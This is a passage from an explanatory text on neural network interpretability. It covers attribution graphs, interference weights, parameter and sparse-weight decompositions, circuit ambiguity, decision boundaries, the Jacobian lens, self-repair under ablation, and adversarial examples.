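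Some computations need intermediate latents, as a simple addition example shows. A latent that reads two numbers a and b receives an input of the form f(a) + g(b), and it is active when that input exceeds a threshold. Suppose it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these sums total f(1) + f(2) + g(3) + g(4), and so do its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of those last two inputs must therefore also exceed the threshold, so no single latent of this kind can detect only "the sum is 5".

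Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku solves 36 + 59 through intermediate latents such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". These feed latents for sums ending in 5, while a separate route estimates the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the tens digit unchanged. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91.

### Where the graphs fail

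Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in these examples the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Many of the failures occur because the graph holds attention patterns fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting step. For a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" beside the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

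Tracing can also fail on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on those tokens were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive latents by default, although it can matter that a latent is inactive. In Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress latents for "can't answer". To explain a wrong answer about an unfamiliar name, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents stayed off.

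A later method, published in July 2025 by Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, explains attention patterns through interactions between pairs of latents and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. A head's attention score is a dot product of two vectors, each approximately a sum over latents, so the score splits into one contribution for each pair of latents. With a hundred active latents at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs. Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that looking at heads separately may still mislead, because several heads can share one behaviour.

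Researchers also disagree about whether tracing needs transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that neurons did substantially worse than both kinds of transcoder, but they tested neurons by setting all values below a threshold to zero. The newer result fits with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so they are worth trying first.

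### Links that are only accidents

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. The dot products between latents' output and input vectors are the same for every prompt, but they don't work well as a general map of the connections between latents. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that when directions overlap, a dot product between two latents mixes any connection the network learned with an accidental one, called an interference weight.

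If a latent in a stream of width 4,096 has 10 million possible partners with random directions, its absolute cosine with a typical partner will be about 0.016. About 14,000 partners will have an absolute cosine above 0.05 by chance, and the largest will be around 0.08. A real connection with a cosine of 0.05 would be hard to find among these chance overlaps. On a single prompt, most of the overlaps have no effect because their source latents are inactive, which is why attribution graphs are easier to interpret.

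Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap with a small network that stored 128 features in 16 dimensions while computing a known set of connections. The learned and accidental connections overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. In a simpler version, training a second network from different random weights helped tell them apart, because the real connections were clearly positive in both networks while the accidental ones varied. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and they couldn't keep all the realistic properties of the larger example when they trained it to completion.

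One way to define an accidental weight is to compare the network's connections with those it would learn if its features didn't have to share dimensions. Another is to remove a single connection and check whether the network's predictions get worse. Both are impractical for large models, since 10 million latents have 100 trillion possible pairs.

A cheaper method multiplies each dot product by a measure of how often the two latents are active together:

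(vₛ·eₜ) × average of (zₛ·zₜ) / average of zₜ

Scoring connections by co-activation removes those between latents that are never active together. This includes pairs in which one latent always switches the other off, so their connection scores 0 however important it is.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs, and found that some were accidental. For the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the strongest direct connection to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the network normally outweighed it. This connection runs from an input token to an output token, so a faulty dictionary can't have caused it.

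Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changes the predictions and whether the change helps. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. The connections with the greatest effect on predictions were nearly all helpful, but both kinds were common among those with moderate effects.

Ranking connections by effect made it possible to remove 70% of them while increasing the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats. Removing 85% increased it by 0.07 nats. For comparison, the model's final training error was about 3.3 nats. However, in a random sample of 7,765 connections, almost half were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit might take only 2.4% of the connections, but that is still about 8 million, more than twice the number of weights in the original model. Removing accidental connections therefore makes individual latents easier to understand, but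 it doesn't give a short description of the whole network.

### Splitting the weights into components

Transcoders describe a substitute for the MLP, so their explanations may not match the mechanism in the weights. Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. It writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the activation h along v and writes the result along u, adding (v·h)u to the output. If h = (3, 1), v = (1, −1) and u = (2, 0), then v·h = 2, so the piece adds 2 × (2, 0) = (4, 0). There can be more pieces than dimensions, so the method can handle features in superposition.

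*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applies this to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Training favours decompositions that need few pieces at a time, and requires that the output stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is partly or fully removed.

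The words "any combination" matter because two pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose the output is 1 + a − b, and two pieces supply a = 1 and b = 1. Removing both leaves the output at 1, but removing only one changes it to 0 or 2. If we only tested removing both together, we would wrongly conclude that they are unused. To find such cases, the training procedure searches for the combinations that damage the output most.

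The decomposition covered 24 weight matrices. Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. These are the prediction errors under different conditions:

| Pieces kept | Prediction error (nats) | Share of original training needed to reach this error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
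| Only pieces with estimated importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |

As the last column shows, the model with only the pieces above 0.1 predicts about as well as it did after 11% of its training. Deliberate attacks, which search for the worst combination of supposedly unneeded pieces, do more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Some pieces that the method marks as unneeded therefore matter in certain combinations, although Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable.

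Sparse dictionaries such as transcoders split their latents further as they get larger, but the pieces avoid this problem. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use barely changed. The method also applies to attention, where many pieces span several heads. One pair of pieces caused most heads in a layer to attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention.

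In the main comparison, the decomposition needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same prediction error. But the two methods had different training objectives, and the clear advantage disappeared when Braun and colleagues matched them. The small size of the model is a more serious limit, since no one has yet shown that the method works as well on a model hundreds of times larger.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) reduces the work by approximating W as the product of two matrices with mostly zero entries. Each unit between them depends on only a few input coordinates and affects only a few output coordinates. The method used less than 1% of the data that transcoders and a version of parameter decomposition needed for similar accuracy, and it worked on one matrix of a model with 27 billion weights. When Yan and colleagues replaced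 all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, they had to retrain the nonzero entries to correct the accumulated errors.

The resulting circuits need fewer connections, but they may still not explain the computation, because their coordinates may have no clear meaning.

### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this for models that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

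They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the circuit, the smallest set of units that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Removing a circuit's units from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

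The circuit for closing strings has only 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which closing mark the model outputs.

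Gao and colleagues used a circuit for nested lists to predict when a model would make mistakes. The model has to close a list inside another list with two brackets. An attention head estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 in a text of 20 tokens but only 0.01 in a text of 200. They therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did, even with all its units in place. An extra open bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a simple list with two brackets.

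Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Each of the three circuits they examined in detail took roughly a day of a researcher's work. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best ordinary ones.

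A sparse model could help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with maps that convert their activations to and from those of an ordinary four-layer model. When they changed the unit in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, and mapped that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect.

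A small circuit can still be the wrong explanation of how a model performs a task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but found evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the models' actual computations. The search can select any small set of units that performs the task when the rest are frozen, and such a set may do the task differently from the complete model.

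### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

Even perfect measurements may not single out one circuit. Take a network with four hidden units and four possible inputs. Each unit has the value 1 for two of the inputs and 0 for the others:

| Unit | Active for inputs |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 3 and 4 |
| C | 1 and 3 |
| D | 2 and 4 |

Let s be the sum of the units and let the output be s − ReLU(s − 1), which is 1 if at least one unit is active and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 for all four inputs. Units A and B are enough to produce it, and so are C and D. These two circuits share no units and are the same size.

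Ablation doesn't identify a unique circuit here. Removing any single unit leaves every output unchanged, so each looks unnecessary. Both circuits pass the stricter test with all combinations, because removing C, D or both has no effect as long as A and B remain, and vice versa. The network contains two sufficient circuits, so it's correct to say that A and B are sufficient but not that they are "the" circuit.

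More varied inputs can rule out some candidates. If a fifth input activates only A, then C and D are no longer sufficient. Circuits found on a narrow set of prompts are therefore especially likely to have alternatives that also fit those prompts.

### Finding the smallest circuit can be intractable

The same example, with more units and inputs, shows why searching for circuits is hard. A set of units is sufficient if every input activates at least one of them. Finding the smallest such set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so, as with counting linear regions, there is probably no fast method that always works. Checking every subset quickly becomes infeasible as the number of units grows, since 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁹⁰.

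Related searches have the same difficulty. Yan and colleagues note that finding the best sparse factors for a weight matrix is NP-hard, so they use an approximate method.

These are worst-case results about finding the best answer, and finding a good one can be much easier. In the set cover example, a simple method is to repeatedly add the unit that covers the most remaining inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the resulting circuit is at most about eight times as large as the smallest one. This guarantee doesn't extend to networks where units can cancel each other out, but a researcher can still remove units one at a time until no single unit can be removed without breaking the circuit. This takes at most about n² tests for n units, though the resulting circuit may not be the smallest.

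Checking a proposed circuit is also much easier than finding the best one. The check requires a set of inputs, a stated rule for replacing the removed units, and enough runs of the model to compare the outputs. The most convincing checks use inputs that were not used in the search, as when the nested-list circuit correctly predicted mistakes on long lists.

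## Which parts of a feature space determine the decision

Tracing a circuit shows how a network may arrive at an answer. Finding which changes to an activation vector would change that answer is a separate problem, which we can solve exactly at the last layer.

### Flat boundaries at the last layer

A classifier's last step gives each class i a score, wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h is the last activation vector and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and constant for that class. The class with the highest score wins. A language model does the same with one vector for every token in its vocabulary. Converting the scores into probabilities doesn't change their order, so class i beats class j when

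(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) > 0

The boundary between the two classes is the set of points where the left side equals 0. This condition is a single linear equation, so the boundary is flat in any number of dimensions. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The distance from h to the boundary is the absolute value of the left side divided by the length of wᵢ − wⱼ.

Suppose h = (2, 1, 5), the weights for "cat" are (1, 0, 1), the weights for "dog" are (0, 1, 1) and there are no constants. The scores are 7 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", so "cat" wins. The scores differ by 1, and the difference between the weights, (1, −1, 0), has length 1.41, so h is 1/1.41 = 0.71 from the boundary. The nearest boundary point is (1.5, 1.5, 5), where both scores are 6.5. The third coordinate supplies 5 of the 7 points for "cat", but it adds the same amount to "dog", so changing it cannot affect the choice.

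With ten classes, the comparisons between class scores depend on at most nine directions, which are the differences between one class's weights and each of the others'. In a layer of width 64, at least 55 dimensions therefore have no effect on which class scores highest. Language models usually have more tokens than dimensions, so every dimension may affect which token scores highest, but the comparison between any two tokens still depends on a single direction.

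### The same boundary seen from the input

Flat boundaries give each class a convex region, so if two activations belong to "cat", every point on the straight line between them does too. This may not hold when we map the boundary back to the input space. Suppose the hand-made network that computes the distance between two numbers classifies them as "far apart" when its output is above 1. The boundary is the single plane h₁ + h₂ = 1 in its three-dimensional feature space, but it becomes two parallel lines in the input space, x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₂ − x₁ = 1, with "far apart" on the outer side of each. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) are both far apart, but (2, 2), halfway between them, isn't.

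The activations for those two inputs are (2, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 3). Their midpoint is (1, 1, 3), which the last layer classifies as "far apart". No input produces that activation, because h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. A last-layer region can therefore contain many points that no input produces. In deeper networks, each ReLU can bend the boundary again, and folding can copy one piece of it to many places in the input space.

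Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, studied both the pixel space and the feature space of a 20-layer image network with ten classes and 64 numbers in its last hidden layer. Finding the boundary point nearest to a given activation in that layer is a convex problem, so standard methods find the true minimum distance. Every activation closer to the given one than that distance is certain to get the same class. Finding a picture that produces a chosen activation is much harder, because several pictures can produce the same activation and a search over pixels may get stuck at a solution that isn't the closest.

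Most test pictures were far from the last-layer boundaries and fairly close to the convex hull of the training pictures' activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Ambiguous pictures were closer to the boundaries and farther from the hull. But a picture that is far from a boundary in the last layer may still be close to it in pixels. If the earlier layers can enlarge a change by up to 100 times, a last-layer distance of 0.71 only guarantees that pixel changes with a total length under 0.0071 won't change the decision.

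### Where a language model's answer becomes readable

In a transformer, we can apply the model's last step to the residual stream after every layer and see where the right answer starts to score highest. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) did this for 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, and also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at the last token of the prompt. For the MLP outputs, the estimated dimension usually peaked in the middle of the model, and the sharpest gain in accuracy tended to come at or just after that peak. The peak appeared only on tasks where the model's final accuracy was well above chance.

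Joshi and colleagues call this a correlation, and the pattern isn't universal. When Pythia models did arithmetic, accuracy in the larger ones began to rise after a low point in the estimated dimension of the residual stream. Once models that were only guessing were left out, estimates in the last layer didn't predict which models were more accurate. Such estimates don't measure the true dimension of the data, so the link is between accuracy and a pattern in neighbour distances. Nobody changed that pattern to see whether the answers would change.

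The accuracy curve shows only where in the network the answer is readable in the coordinates of the output. An earlier layer may already represent the answer along other directions, which later layers then convert to those coordinates.

### A direction with high variance and little effect

How much a direction matters to the output depends on how much activations vary along it and how strongly later layers respond to that variation. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 100 along direction A and 1 along direction B, and later layers multiply changes along A by 0.001 and changes along B by 1. Typical variation along A then moves the output by 0.1, and typical variation along B moves it by 1. But A has 10,000 times the variance of B, so a sparse autoencoder that minimizes squared error will use its latents to reconstruct variation along A.

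Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a case like this in GPT-2 small. They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained for their effect on the model. To train the second kind, they put the rebuilt activation back into the model and penalized changes in the predicted probabilities and later layers' activations, but not errors in rebuilding the layer itself.

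They then plotted the dictionary directions of both SAEs for the input to the 11th layer. One region of the plot contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and two from the other SAE. The 593 had no common topic, but they all pointed partly away from the direction of greatest variance in that layer. To test whether this direction affects the model's predictions, Braun and colleagues replaced each activation's component along it with the component from a different text, at every token after the first. The KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions in the top 30 by variance.

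The direction may still be useful, because it is almost exactly the direction of the enormous activations that GPT-2 produces at the first token, and the test didn't change those activations. At that token, the SAE trained for effect reproduced the component with a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.26 elsewhere. The swapped values also came from real text, so the test shows only that variation within the normal range hardly matters. Some of the 593 latents were individually interpretable, so not all of them were wasted.

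At the input to the seventh layer, the ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token and raised the prediction error by 0.145 nats, while the SAE trained for effect needed 37 and raised it by 0.125. Its latents were at least as interpretable. The penalty on later layers mattered because SAEs trained only on the final predictions got the outputs right but produced quite different activations in those layers. Both new kinds took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary SAE.

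### The Jacobian lens

A small part of an activation can also have a large effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a report from Anthropic, looks for such parts with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one token changes the final layer's residual stream at that token and at later ones. They averaged the resulting Jacobians over token positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix J per layer. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

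Suppose the output vector for "Austin" is (0, 1) and a middle layer's activation is (1, 0). Their dot product is 0, so applying the output step directly to the activation gives "Austin" a score of 0. But if later layers on average add 0.8 times the first coordinate to the second, J turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.8), and the score becomes 0.8. At this layer, the direction for "Austin" is therefore (0.8, 1) instead of (0, 1).

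Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one prompt, but it also gives a score of 0 to a direction that promotes "Austin" in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, however important the direction is in each context.

The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of combinations of a few of these directions with nonnegative weights. In most of their experiments, the researchers read, swapped or removed the lens directions themselves. In a few comparisons, they tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of an activation by splitting a concept's vector into its closest J-space approximation and a remainder, and testing each separately.

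One of these comparisons asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the model's choice for another item and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. Another used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The researchers replaced the middle step, "spider", with another, such as "ant", and checked whether the matching answer, 6, became the most likely output.

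| | Naming an item | Unstated middle step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Same, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

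When the task is to name an item, the result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The researchers also rescaled all the swaps to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The figures of 59% and 5% therefore compare the two parts' effects at equal length, not their contributions at natural size. The questions with a middle step are better evidence, because the swapped word isn't the answer. Swapping the middle step also took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so it's unlikely that the direction for "ant" worked only because it contained some of the direction for "6".

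Also, the lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and its lists were mostly meaningless in the first third of the model. The researchers regard it as approximate and incomplete.

Whether a part matters also depends on the decision, because a direction can control what a model reports about a text without influencing how it continues the text. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Another test involved the number of characters in a line. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping number directions had no effect. When asked for the count, it answered 46, and the same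 kind of swap changed this to 65. These tests used only eight and eleven passages, but the contrast was clear in nearly all of them.

### Why removing a part can mislead

Ablation seems to be the obvious way to find out which parts matter, but later layers can react to the removal. Take two routes to an output. An early layer detects a feature u, which is 1 when present. Route A copies it, so a = u. A later route B adds whatever is missing, b = ReLU(u − a), and the output is a + b. When the feature is present:

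| Removed | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either route alone doesn't change the output, even though A produces all of it in the normal run and B contributes nothing. Ablating A while holding B at its normal value of 0 shows this, because the output then falls to 0.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts about facts and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the predicted token. Its total effect is the change in that score when its output is replaced with its output from another prompt and the later layers are recomputed. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect,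 although we might expect it to be larger if later layers depended on the replaced output. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

Part of this came from other attention layers increasing their contribution, as B does. Another part came from MLPs in late layers that normally lower the score of the leading token. When an attention layer stopped promoting the token, these MLPs lowered its score less. This can look the same as a backup. If A writes 1 and a later MLP writes −0.7 times A's value, the output is 0.3. Removing A then lowers the output by 0.3 instead of 1, so the network seems to make up for 70% of the loss, although nothing has replaced A's contribution.

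McGrath and colleagues trained their model without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, so practice with missing parts can't explain the compensation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) also found compensation when they removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts, in several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the removal, and the model did better without the head.

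A surprising share of the repair, possibly 30%, came from the normalization step just before the output. Suppose the final stream is (4, 3), the first coordinate promotes the right token, and a head has contributed (1, 0). The stream has length 5, so after scaling to length 1 the token's score is 4/5 = 0.8. Without the head, the stream is (3, 3), with length 4.24, and the score is 0.71. If the stream were still divided by 5, the score would be 3/5 = 0.6. Normalization therefore reduces the loss from 0.2 to 0.09 without any compensation from later layers.

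Layers correct each other even in an intact network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two additions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. Layers further apart didn't show this opposition. It was also absent early in training and in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

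Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by changing the strength of the earlier layer's addition. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction, which would look like repair in an ablation study. In the pairs with clear opposition, the next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. For example, if a layer adds (1, 1) to the stream and the next adds (−1, 0.5), the sum is (0, 1.5). The feature along the first coordinate lasts for only one layer, but an SAE trained on the stream between the two layers would still find it.

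Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this. The directions they examined cover only a modest part of what the earlier layer adds, at least 15% of its squared length.

Removing parts together reveals backups like B, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP steps, which form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Holding later layers at their normal values takes less compute and prevents them from compensating, but it also blocks the ordinary indirect effects of a layer that mainly supplies information to later ones. A layer that works out "Texas" so that a later layer can find "Austin" would then seem unimportant. It is therefore best to report the effect of removing a part both with later layers held fixed and with them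 free to change, since a large gap between the two shows that something later reacts to that part.

### Many small changes add up

All the interventions so far change a part of the activation chosen by a researcher. An adversarial example instead changes the input, usually too slightly for people to notice, and makes the network give a wrong answer.

A linear score shows how this is possible. A score for a picture of 150,528 numbers might multiply each number by a weight of +1 or −1 and add the results. If we change every number by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 = 1,505. If we choose the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 4. If the numbers in the picture varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would have a standard deviation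 of about 97. The aligned change therefore shifts the score far more than the normal differences between such pictures do, while random noise of the same size barely affects it.

According to one account of adversarial examples, networks are close enough to linear over short distances that tiny changes add up across a large input, and an attacker can use the gradient to calculate whether to raise or lower each input value. This explains why attacks are easy, but not why training produces weights that so many imperceptible changes can exploit.

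Another explanation is that the patterns altered in an attack do help to predict the class. A faint texture may be useful for classifying a picture even though people don't notice it, and training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using that texture. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and others altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, labelled each picture with the wrong class the network had chosen, and trained a new network on the result. The new network still classified ordinary pictures much better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary pictures too.

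According to the superposition account, interference between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In the earlier example of a layer with 65,536 features and typical overlaps of 0.015, suppose an attacker changes every feature except one target by 0.01, choosing up or down for each so that their effects on the target's reading add up. The reading then shifts by about 8, whereas random changes of the same size shift it by about 0.04. If the feature directions were perpendicular, changing the other features would not affect the reading.

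In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack rose as features became rarer, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to extend this to real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link in both directions. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis showed only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) also argues, using toy models and public datasets, that attacks exploit the interference between superposed features.

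The toy models are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, but it can't be the only cause, since the linear score above is easy to attack and stores no overlapping features. Fragile patterns could also explain the ResNet18 result, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such patterns, and a network that represents fewer features needs less superposition. To separate the two explanations in a large network, someone would have to reduce the overlap between features without removing any, then check whether attacks become harder.
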